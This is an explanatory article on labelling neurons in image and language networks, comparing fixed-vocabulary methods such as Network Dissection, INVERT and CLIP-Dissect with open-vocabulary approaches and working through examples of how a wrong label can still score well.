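# Finding concepts that fixed neuron vocabularies miss, and testing whether they are real

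## Labelling a neuron, and what counts as a new concept

Neuron labelling means describing in words what makes one unit of a neural network respond. A network that recognises photographs contains thousands of these units, and nobody chooses what each one responds to. Training adjusts the strengths of their connections until the network as a whole gives good answers. To learn how the network arrives at those answers, researchers study the units after training, often one at a time, and try to label each with a word or phrase, such as "dog" or "references to the 1980s". This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reconstruct a network's internal computations from its parts.

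Many labelling methods choose a neuron's label from a fixed list of phrases. If the right phrase is not on the list, the method returns the nearest wrong one. Newer methods have a language model write the phrase instead, but a language model can write a plausible phrase for almost anything. We therefore need a way to test whether a phrase from outside the list names something that the network really picks out.

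### Activations, labels and the search for a fit

A neuron is one unit of a network. For each input it returns a single number, called its activation. In some image networks the unit is a channel of a convolutional layer. The channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture, and researchers pool the grid into one number by taking its average or maximum. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) place the neurons of language models in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive.

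To label a neuron, a researcher runs a set of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and records the neuron's activation for each. The inputs with the highest activations are the neuron's exemplars. If the top twenty pictures all show dogs, "dog" is an obvious first guess. But the guess depends on the dataset. A neuron that responds to anchors will seem to respond to something else if the dataset contains no anchors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) cites a 2021 finding that neurons in the language model BERT looked interpretable on one dataset but seemed to do something completely different on another.

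A label is more than a caption for the exemplars. Oikarinen and colleagues treat it as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so a good label lets a reader predict which inputs will produce a high activation and which will not. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this as a search. Let f(x) be the neuron's activation on input x, and c(x) the probability that concept c is present in x. Given a candidate list C and a probing dataset D, the method returns

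ĉ = the concept c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D)

where sim is some measure of agreement between the activations and the presence of the concept. This is roughly machine learning run backwards. Training holds a human concept fixed and searches for a network to match it; labelling holds the neuron fixed and searches for a concept.

The parallel lets Yan and colleagues apply a guarantee from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen label's true agreement with the neuron is at most 2r below the best label's, where r shrinks as the probing dataset grows. If sim is plain accuracy and the dataset holds n independently drawn inputs, then r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 images, 1,000 candidate words and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.046. With 30,000 words it is at most about 0.053, so a much longer list raises the bound only slightly. But the guarantee only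 compares the chosen label with the best one in C, so if the neuron responds to something that C lacks, the label will be wrong even though the theorem holds.

Two terms describe methods that try to overcome the limits of a fixed vocabulary. An open-vocabulary method can score any concept the user supplies, while a free-form method generates the label as text, without a candidate list. Authors use these terms inconsistently. Feldhus and Kopf apply "open-vocabulary" to descriptions that a language model writes, whereas *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses it for a method that still needs a set of concepts from the user, the size of which is limited by computer memory. For free-form labels of language-model neurons, the usual measure of agreement is the simulation score. A second language model uses the label to predict the neuron's activations on a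 set of inputs, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Many neurons don't fit a single label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, which lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. Giving such a neuron one description yields a vague generalisation, according to *NeuronScope* (2026). Researchers can look for better units with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. They label each direction, called a latent, just as they would a neuron. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including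 ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who scored both kinds of unit blind found the latents much more interpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) acknowledges that neurons tend to be harder to interpret, but it uses them to repeat an earlier case study of learned units and gets analogous results.

### Four senses of "new"

A researcher who reports a new concept can mean any of four things, and they ask very different amounts of the evidence.

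The least demanding sense of "new" is that the concept is absent from the candidate list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a language model repeatedly proposes labels for neurons in image networks, and reports that a generated label beat the starting vocabulary for 25% of neurons on average. That vocabulary was the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so the new concepts include "weightlifting". To support such a claim, a researcher has to show that the label beats every entry on the list, including near-synonyms, on inputs that weren't used to find it. Even then, the claim is partly about the list, because adding a few thousand words to it could mean the concept was no longer new, even though the network hadn't changed.

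A concept may also appear in the probing dataset's images but not in its annotations. Methods that compare activations with human annotations cannot score it, because no record exists of which images contain it. Researchers have to create that record by annotating the images again, having another model estimate where the concept appears, or generating new images of it, and then check that the activations match. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers who use generated images usually count every ordinary image in the dataset as lacking the concept, though some of them contain it. If the concept is missing from the original images too, none of the exemplars can show it, so researchers need new inputs before they have anything to label.

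In the third sense, a concept is new if the word for it is absent from the network's training text. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, study a network trained on video recorded from one small child's viewpoint, paired with transcripts of what the parents said. The word "rug" is not in the training vocabulary, yet their method labels one neuron "rug". The evidence here consists of a search of the training text for the word, its synonyms and plurals, and a test that the neuron picks out rugs better than the best match in an untrained network. "Rug" was already on the list of 30,427 candidate words, so the concept is new in the third sense but not in the first. The claim is also only about words, because Feldhus and Kopf think it unlikely that a model can represent a concept entirely absent from its training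 data, and a child's home may well have rugs in it.

Finally, a concept may be unknown to human experts. Measurements on the network alone cannot establish this, because a neuron can track a quirk of the data as closely as a fact of nature. A biologist would check whether the pattern appears in data from other laboratories, whether the literature already describes it under another name, and whether an experiment confirms it. Annotated datasets help little because, as Feldhus and Kopf observe, they exclude concepts that are not obvious to a human observer. Free-form labels avoid that restriction, but a fluent description of something familiar can be mistaken for a discovery.

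### Two causal questions

A label such as "stop sign" can mean that a stop sign in the picture makes the neuron fire, or that the neuron's firing changes what the network does. Oikarinen and colleagues write these two causal relationships as separate functions. The first maps the input to the neuron's activation, and the second maps an activation value, which the researcher may set by hand, through the remaining layers to the output, with the other neurons in the layer left as they were. They think an ideal account would cover both, possibly with a different label for each.

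Exemplars alone can't establish what makes a neuron fire or what its activation does later in the network, since they show only that the concept and the activation occur together. To test the input side, a researcher can edit the stop sign out of the picture and see whether the activation falls. To test the output side, the researcher has to change the activation itself and observe what happens later in the network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes information that a network encodes from information that it uses. In its example, a language model continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year in a form that the model uses, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron may fire reliably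 on years, but its activation did not determine the answer.

The inputs that activate a neuron don't always indicate its effect on the output. A neuron with clear exemplars may have little or no effect because later layers give it almost no weight, or because other neurons carry the same information. Another neuron may push the output towards a topic even though its exemplars show no clear pattern. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an intelligible effect on the output, and found that latents rarely scored high on both. Steering (changing a latent's activation to push the model's text towards a concept) worked two to three times better once they filtered out latents with low output scores.

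In one self-driving model, what a latent responded to did match its effect on braking, though the researchers had to measure the two separately to find this out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports an experiment in which they edited road scenes by turning a green light red, adding a stop sign or adding a pedestrian. They then raised individual latents by hand and measured the change in braking. Among the latents most responsive to each edit, those that responded more strongly also tended to affect braking more strongly, in the expected direction. But the researchers chose these latents for their response to the edit, so the result doesn't show how many others affect braking without responding to any of these scenes.

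### What a test has to exclude

A label that scores well can still be wrong in several ways, so a test is useful only to the extent that it rules out rival explanations.

The neuron may respond to a feature that is only correlated with the labelled concept. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and has a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. As long as the markings and the opacity appear on the same images, the label predicts the neuron's activations well. A doctor who relied on the label could make a harmful treatment decision.

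A label may also be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on pets. A test that uses only the pictures that activate the neuron cannot distinguish "animal" from "pet", because both labels fit all of those pictures. A test that uses only the pictures that fit the label gives "dog" a perfect score, because both dogs activate the neuron, even though the label leaves out the cat. Only "pet" passes both tests. A label can also be too narrow when a neuron is polysemantic. If a neuron fires on both cats and cars, "cat" describes only part of what activates it.

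Some labels hold only for the strongest activations. A label written from exemplars is based on a tiny share of the probing dataset, and perhaps the most common check, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, is to show people highly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits them. This check leaves out inputs that activate the neuron moderately, though there may be far more of them. To test whether a label holds beyond the strongest activations, a researcher has to sample across the whole range, using data that was not used to write the label.

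The score can also be an artefact of the method that produced it. Zaigrajew and colleagues used generated pictures to search for labels, then scored the labels on a benchmark whose pictures came from the same image generator. When they switched to a different generator for the search, the benchmark scores dropped but stayed above those of competing methods. On a test without generated pictures, the switch made little difference. So part of the original score came from using the same generator for both. Feldhus and Kopf warn of a similar problem with simulation scores. A high score may reflect the pattern-matching ability of the language model that predicts the activations, and it is hard to tell from the score whether the label is responsible.

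### How a wrong label scores 0.95

One widely used measure, AUC, makes the problem of correlated features easy to see in numbers. AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. Writing a⁺ for the activation on the first input and a⁻ for the activation on the second,

AUC = P(a⁺ > a⁻) + ½ P(a⁺ = a⁻)

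A label that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1, and one with no bearing on the neuron gets 0.5. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this quantity "inverse AUC" and keep the plain name for the calculation in which concept and activation trade places.)

A neuron that returns 1 when a picture contains water and 0 otherwise scores 0.95 for the label "boat" if water appears in 95% of boat pictures and 5% of the rest. The score is the probability that a random boat picture has a higher activation than a random picture without a boat, counting ties as half. The boat picture has the higher activation if it shows water and the other does not, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The two tie if both show water or neither does. Each of those cases has probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so ties have a total probability of 0.095. Half of that is 0.0475, which brings the score to 0.95.

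The correct label, "water", would score 1, so a method with "water" on its list would choose it. If the list lacks "water", "boat" looks like a success at 0.95. The AUC also doesn't reflect how common boats are. If one picture in a hundred shows a boat, only about 16% of the pictures that activate this neuron contain one.

The guarantee is also weaker for rare concepts, and a concept missing from a short list may well be rare. In the analysis by Yan and colleagues, the margin r for AUC is the margin for accuracy divided by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of the probing dataset that contains the concept. For a concept in one picture out of a thousand, the AUC margin is about 32 times the accuracy margin. The shortfall of 0.046 calculated earlier then rises above 1, which guarantees nothing because AUC never exceeds 1.

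A larger dataset narrows that margin, but it doesn't reveal the mistake in the label "boat", because more pictures of the same kind would only pin down the 0.95 more exactly. The mistake shows up when the data includes water without boats, for instance in a contrast set, which here means pictures without boats that resemble pictures with them. When pictures of boats are compared with lakes and beaches that show water but no boat, the label "boat" scores 0.475, slightly worse than a coin toss.

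## Labels chosen from a list: Network Dissection to open-vocabulary segmentation

The water neuron in the last example got the label "boat" because its list lacked "water". Every real list also lacks some concepts, and which ones depends on how people compiled it. Since 2017 researchers have made such lists far longer and easier to use. They began by joining entries with AND, OR and NOT, and later replaced human annotators with models that match words to pictures.

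### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to label the channels of convolutional image networks without a person having to study each one. This required images with the concepts already marked, so they merged five annotated datasets into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) gives its size as over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most annotations mark the exact pixels that show the concept, but scene and texture annotations cover the whole image.

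Bau and colleagues removed some concepts when they compiled the list of labels for Broden. They kept only labels with at least ten images, merged synonyms and ignored words for position such as "left" and "top". A black pixel that one source collection had marked "left front cat leg" carries three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden therefore has no label for a neuron that responds only to left legs.

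To score a concept, they compare the area where the neuron is active with the area that the concept occupies. They enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the picture and keep only the places where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5% for the whole dataset. If M(x) is the set of active pixels in picture x, and L(x) the set of pixels annotated with the concept, the score is

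IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

with both sums running over the pictures. This is intersection over union: the number of pixels in both areas, divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label, and the neuron counts as a detector for it if the score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose that a small probing dataset has 200,000 pixels and that a neuron responds to vertical rails. The 1,000 pixels in its top 0.5% all show rails, but nobody has annotated rails. Of these pixels, 300 belong to cradles, 200 to fire escapes and 100 to buses, while the other 400 are scattered over many different things. The dataset contains 1,500 cradle pixels, 1,000 fire-escape pixels and 500 bus pixels in total. The scores are then

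- "cradle": 300 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 300) ≈ 0.136
- "fire escape": 200 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 200) ≈ 0.111
- "bus": 100 / (1,000 + 500 − 100) ≈ 0.071

The method returns "cradle", which scores more than three times the threshold for a detector. If someone had annotated exactly these rails, "vertical rails" would have scored 1.

Something similar may have happened to a neuron that Bau and colleagues show from a scene-recognition network. A person had labelled it "horizontal lines", and their method labelled it "crosswalk". They treat these as two descriptions of the same visual concept, but the labels would lead us to expect different responses to a picture of a staircase. They acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept that is absent from Broden. The failure in the rails example is harder to notice, because the neuron scores well enough but gets the wrong label.

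Bau and colleagues' human evaluation suggests that the gaps in the list matter most for simple visual features. Raters looked at patches from 15 pictures per neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the neurons that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden's colours and textures, which fit only a minority of the neurons there.

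Network Dissection tested whether units match concepts only because its list is long, at 1,197 concepts. It replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures of those channels, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the matches are not just a product of the long list. This test doesn't show whether any particular label is right.

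### Joining the entries with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Broden's annotations but allowed a label to be a formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The search starts with the best single concepts, joins each to other concepts on the list, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

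Formulas described neurons better than single concepts did, but much remained unexplained. In a scene-recognition network, the mean IoU for the best label rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that also includes tennis courts, baseball fields and several other pitches, but excludes football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The neuron responds to sports fields in general, and Broden lists enough kinds of sports field for a formula to cover most of them. Mu and Andreas suggest that the remaining mismatch may come from noisy activations, neuron errors, or concepts absent from Broden.

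They found a case of the last kind when they inspected 128 neurons by hand. The formula for one neuron was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". From the pictures they could tell that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotations. The formula was a useful clue, but they had to supply the phrase "vertical rails" themselves. Of the 88 neurons in the sample that had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, 28 had formulas like this one, with no obvious relation between the words.

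In the made-up example, a longer formula would not have found the phrase. "Cradle OR fire escape" scores 500/3,000, about 0.167, and adding "bus" raises the score to 600/3,400, about 0.176, which is the best that any formula made from these three words can do. A formula gives the same result for any two pixels with the same annotations, so if a cradle's rail and mattress are both annotated "cradle" and "white", no combination of AND, OR and NOT can include the rail and exclude the mattress. A formula can cover a missing concept only if the boundaries of listed concepts already separate it from everything else, as they nearly do for sports fields.

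A better search does not remove this limit either. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search can miss the best formula, and proposes a search that is certain to find it. In the rails example, that search would return the formula that scores 0.176.

An uninformative formula can also score highly. Mu and Andreas applied their method to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The list contained the 2,000 most common words in the data, parts of speech, and four levels of word overlap between the sentences. For one neuron, the best formula required the first sentence to contain a common noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". It scored 0.586, the highest of their four printed examples, yet they mark the neuron "unclear". A formula that most sentence pairs satisfy will score well for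 any neuron that fires on most of them.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, kept the formulas but removed the need to mark pixels. Their method, INVERT, scores a formula by AUC, which requires labels for which concepts each picture contains, but not where they appear. For networks trained on ImageNet, the list consisted of the 1,000 class names and 473 broader categories, taken from a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. They tested the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each one stands for a class. In three ImageNet networks, INVERT gave the right class name for 73% to 87% of these neurons, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which was run with rectangles drawn around the objects instead of exact outlines. More importantly,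 the test did not include any neurons whose correct label was missing from the list.

INVERT labelled hidden neuron 154 of an ImageNet network "African chameleon", but the correct label was missing from its list. Earlier research had found that such networks respond to Chinese watermarks, so Bykov and colleagues stamped random Chinese text on 50 pictures and random Latin text on another 50, then added the pictures and the two new labels to the data. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron also has one of the three largest weights to the network's output for "carton", so the network may rely partly on Chinese text to recognise cardboard boxes, which would be a flaw.

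The old label had passed INVERT's test of statistical significance, which checks whether pictures of African chameleons activate the neuron differently from other pictures. They can do so even if the neuron responds to something else. The test rules out chance, but not a better concept missing from the list. Here the researchers found the better concept because they already suspected it.

Another experiment by Bykov and colleagues suggests that we can build a concept by combining others if they are roughly its parts. To detect the class "boathouse" in a separate dataset of places, they chose "boat", "house" and "lakeside" from their ImageNet list. For each word, they took the neuron that detected it best, and they used the lowest of the three activations as the combined score. This score detected boathouses better than any one of the neurons did. The method would not work for Chinese text,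 because no combination of animals and household objects describes it.

### CLIP-Dissect: a list without annotations

Adding "Chinese text" to INVERT's list took 50 new pictures, whereas adding a concept to CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes only a word. The method uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or text into a list of numbers, and training makes the numbers for a picture similar to those for its caption. The dot product of the two lists measures how well any text fits any picture.

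CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

1. CLIP compares every picture in the probing dataset with every word on the candidate list. The result is a table with one row per picture and one column per word.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the method records the neuron's activation for each, averaged over the picture.
3. A matching score compares the neuron's activations with each column of the table, and the word with the highest score becomes the label.

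The matching score rewards words that fit the neuron's strongest pictures and penalises words that would fit any neuron's pictures. For each picture x, the method converts CLIP's measurements into probabilities p(t|x), which add up to 1 over the words t on the list. It also gives each picture a weight w(x), which falls from 0.998 for the picture that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others. The score is

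score(t) = Σ log[1 + w(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

where p(t) measures how well the word fits the top pictures of neurons throughout the layer. Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 1.

This formula can miss concepts because its probabilities add up to 1 over the list. Given a picture of something unlisted, it still divides all the probability among the listed words, and one of them will score highest. The formula also counts only 100 pictures, so the label describes the neuron's strongest activations, regardless of how it responds to the rest of the dataset.

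The probing pictures need no annotations, so any collection can be used. The method is open-vocabulary only in the sense that it can score any word the user supplies, although Oikarinen and Weng describe their concepts as "unrestricted". The default list is the 20,000 most common English words. To test how much the list matters, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output neurons of an ImageNet network using different lists and the same pictures. They then used a separate language model to measure how close each label was in meaning to the true class name.

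| Candidate list | Closeness to the true name (1 = identical) |
|---|---|
| 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
| Broden's concepts | 0.420 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| ImageNet's 1,000 class names | 0.975 |

A longer list of common words gives better labels, but the correct 1,000 ImageNet class names do far better than 20,000 common words. ImageNet contains many dog breeds and bird species whose names are rare in everyday English. Broden's concepts also do slightly better than a list of common words more than twice as long. For a hidden neuron, nobody has a list that is certain to contain the correct label.

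CLIP-Dissect was more accurate than Network Dissection even when both used the same list of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng gave both methods Broden's pictures and concepts and tested them on output neurons whose class names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of these neurons, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. For hidden neurons, where no correct answer is available, they judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 chosen at random.

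CLIP-Dissect can sometimes label a concept that appears in none of the probing pictures. In one test, Oikarinen and Weng labeled output neurons of an ImageNet network using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds. The method gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. For example, it identified the neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the neuron and CLIP both respond to whatever those pictures share with herons. An annotation-based method could not do this, because a concept with no annotated pixels has an IoU of 0. But CLIP-Dissect was wrong for about 60% of these neurons. The researchers could tell which labels were wrong because they knew the class each output neuron represents, and they would not have known this for a hidden neuron.

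CLIP also introduces errors. According to Oikarinen and Weng, the method works well only on concepts and pictures that CLIP handles well, and it may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images. Averaging the activation over the picture discards its location, which makes simple local features harder to detect. *CFM* (2026), which labels learned visual concepts by their similarity to words, found that CLIP's text encoder is sensitive to grammar, so placing each word in the usual template sentences made nouns more likely to be chosen as labels. It therefore used separate templates for nouns, verbs and adjectives. It also found that the vocabularies in other recent work were often too limited for fine-grained labels, and merged several sources into a larger one.

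### Masks for any concept the user names

CLIP-Dissect discards information about where in a picture a neuron is active. A 2020 version of Network Dissection kept this information and, as Oikarinen and Weng explain, labelled the probing pictures with a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a class, instead of using human annotators. But the model could recognise only the classes in its training data. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin replace this model with one that accepts class names as text, so users can probe a neuron for any concept they can put into words.

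The user first writes the list of concepts. It may be split into subsets, such as one for whole objects and another for their parts, but no concept may appear in two of them. The segmentation model processes each picture once per subset, assigning every pixel to the most likely concept in that subset. The resulting concept masks replace human annotations. A beam search like that of Mu and Andreas then looks for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU. The search runs separately for five ranges of activation, from weak to strong, so a label for the strongest range doesn't also have to fit weaker activations. This technique comes from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023).

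La Rosa and Gilpin tested what is lost without human annotators by labelling 512 neurons of a scene-recognition network with both the model's masks and the human masks from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. They took their list of labels from the human annotations, so only the masks differed. The average IoU was 0.212 with the model's masks and 0.219 with human masks in the weakest range, and 0.079 and 0.070 in the strongest. These differences are small compared with the variation between neurons, which has a standard deviation of 0.044 in the strongest range.

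The two versions score similarly but often disagree about the labels. In the strongest range, where neurons are usually most specific, the two kinds of mask led to the same concepts only 56% of the time. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" versus "video player" for what is probably the same object. Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin also found that 19% of the concepts rarely or never appeared in the same pictures as their counterparts. They attribute such cases to visual patterns that the list had no word for. The IoU doesn't show which label is better, because each version's score depends on its own masks. If the segmentation model confuses the same things as the network under study, the score goes up.

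The result was worse on Pascal VOC 2012, which has only 20 categories. In a repeat of the test on 50 neurons, the average IoU in the strongest range was 0.077 with human masks and 0.051 with the segmentation model's masks. Four other open-vocabulary segmentation models did no better than 0.058. The short list of categories is a likely reason, because the segmentation model has to give every pixel one of the listed names, while a human annotator can leave a pixel unlabelled.

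The method is meant mainly for datasets that have no suitable human masks. La Rosa and Gilpin tried it on a network that identifies bird species in pictures from the CUB dataset. They listed species names, colours, shapes, parts and coloured parts, and revised the list several times. To compare the annotation-based method, they had to run it on ADE20K's pictures of rooms and streets. Among the best matches it returned for the bird network's strongest activations were "pool table" and "car". "Pool table" had an IoU of 0.328, more than four times the average of 0.077 that the new method reached on bird pictures. The overlap was real, but pictures of rooms and streets could not show which feature of a bird the neuron responds to.

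The older kind of segmentation model, which has a fixed set of classes, had the opposite problem and included "bird" in every label. In the strongest range, its labels covered 67% of the active area on average, but only about 3% of the area they covered was active in that range. "Bird" is true of nearly everything that activates these neurons, but it doesn't explain why a neuron is active on one part of a bird and not the rest.

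### What people thought of the labels

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people with experience of AI evaluation tasks, and excluded three who finished suspiciously quickly. The participants saw a label and the regions of pictures where a neuron was most active. They rated how many of the label's concepts were aligned, precise and relevant, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). A concept was aligned if it appeared in at least some of the regions, precise if it had the right level of detail, and relevant if it helped with the network's task.

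| Source of the masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scene network** | | | |
| Human annotators | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Fixed-class model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Open-vocabulary model | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| **Bird network** | | | |
| Human annotators (on ADE20K pictures) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Fixed-class model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Open-vocabulary model | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

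For the scene network, the difference between human and open-vocabulary masks was not statistically significant. For the bird network, the open-vocabulary labels scored much higher on relevance, but this is weak evidence that they are correct, because a species name helps to tell species apart whether or not the neuron responds to that species. The alignment rating measures correctness more directly, and the fixed-class model scored higher on it with labels that were often just "bird". La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that participants were reluctant to give "bird" a low rating when looking at a picture of a bird, even if only its head or wing was visible. They also note that a single-concept label can only be entirely right or entirely wrong, and that participants tended to be generous.

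Two features of the study limit what the averages can show. The study compares the methods on separate sets of neurons, with 20 per method in each network. A wrong label could also pass the alignment question because of a correlated feature, as "boat" would for the water neuron.

### Repairing a list by hand

The method labeled one neuron in the scene network "trade name", an ADE20K category for brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin looked at the pictures, they thought the neuron responded to shops or shop windows, neither of which was on the list. They added the missing concepts and ran the segmentation model again. The new label included them and had a higher IoU.

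They stress that the user corrects the list, not the label. If the new concept had overlapped less with the neuron's activations than the old ones, the search would have rejected it. That protects against some bad guesses, but the search scored the new concept on the same pictures that inspired it. The search also picks the concept with the highest score, so each added concept is another chance to find a better match by luck. A stricter test would have compared the scores of "shop window" and "trade name" on new pictures, preferably including shop windows without signs and signs away from shops.

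Adding a concept can also change the masks of existing concepts. The segmentation model chooses among all the concepts in a subset, so a new one can take pixels from any of the others. La Rosa and Gilpin saw only minor effects in their experiments, mostly in the parts of formulas that follow NOT, but they expect larger effects if an addition greatly improves the list.

Memory limits how long the list can be. For each picture, the segmentation model produces a score for every concept at every pixel, and all of these scores have to fit in memory at once. With pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and four bytes per score, ADE20K's 150 concepts take about 0.16 gigabytes, while 10,000 concepts would take about 10.5. La Rosa and Gilpin say they would like to test a vocabulary of that size but can't in practice. CLIP-Dissect can use longer lists because it stores one score per word for each picture, instead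 of one per word for each pixel.

A list that is too short also corrupts the masks of concepts that are on it. The segmentation model must give every pixel a name from the list, so it assigns an object that fits none of them to the wrong concept. Any label that uses that concept then becomes less reliable. Adding catch-all entries such as "background" or "other" can help, but only if the model learned to use them in training. Overlapping entries are also a problem. If the list contains both "cat" and "animal", the model must assign each cat to one of them, and which one it picks depends on biases from its training.

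### What a longer list leaves unrepaired

Lengthening the list works when someone has thought of the right phrase, the probing pictures show the concept, and the matching model recognises it. "Shop window" met all three conditions, as did many of the class names that CLIP-Dissect's labels came closer to as its list grew from 3,000 to 20,000 words. A longer list also barely weakens the statistical guarantee of Yan and colleagues.

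But a list of single words leaves out most phrases. 20,000 words form 400 million ordered pairs, and although most are meaningless, some, like "vertical rails", are not. Nobody can list in advance every phrase that might matter. In the cases above, people found the missing phrase by looking at the pictures or because they already suspected it. Zaigrajew and colleagues use a language model for this step. Researchers who keep the list fixed can at least state the limits of doing so. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which measures how neurons in a code-writing model respond to named programming constructs, states that its method can't discover concepts. A neuron that matches none of the constructs may still represent something that isn't on the list.

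A longer list doesn't help when the probing dataset has no pictures of a concept. Adding every bird species to ADE20K's list would not have helped to label the bird network, because a segmentation model can't mark a species in pictures that don't contain it. CLIP-Dissect can label some of these neurons correctly by extrapolating from other pictures, as the heron example shows, but it is wrong more often than right. For "Chinese text", Bykov and colleagues had to make the pictures themselves.

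The matching model's errors also remain, and they are hard to notice because the score depends on that model's own output. In the bird experiment, average IoU in the strongest range varied from 0.042 to 0.077 across five segmentation models using the same neurons, pictures and list. Part of that spread arises because La Rosa and Gilpin had refined the list for the model that scored highest. The wording of entries also mattered, as the masks for parts improved when they wrote "bird's" before the part's name. Bykov and colleagues raise the same concern about CLIP-Dissect and two other methods, MILAN and FALCON, because all three produce labels using an additional model whose own behaviour is unexplained. A longer list can make errors more likely, because the matching model may confuse each new concept with those already listed.

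## Concepts absent from the training words: a model of infant vision

The candidate list for CLIP-Dissect can include words that were absent from the network's training. Ke and colleagues used such a list to find the "rug" neuron in their network trained on one small child's video. Their hypothesis came from developmental psychology, where researchers have argued that infants form visual concepts before they can think in words. The network may likewise have learned to recognise rugs by sight alone.

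### One child's video

The recordings come from a project described in *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021). Infants in the project wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, built their model from the recordings of one boy between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of transcribed video and paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances. They estimate that this covers about 1% of his waking hours and between 0.8% and 2.2% of the language he heard.

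The model, CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), works much like CLIP, with video frames in place of pictures and utterances in place of captions. An image encoder turns the frames into numbers, and a language encoder does the same for the utterances. To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures and checked whether the picture closest to the word was the right one. On frames from the boy's own video, it was right 61.6% of the time across 22 concepts, compared with 25% for guessing. The test can't include "rug", because the word isn't in the transcripts and the language encoder has no numbers for it.

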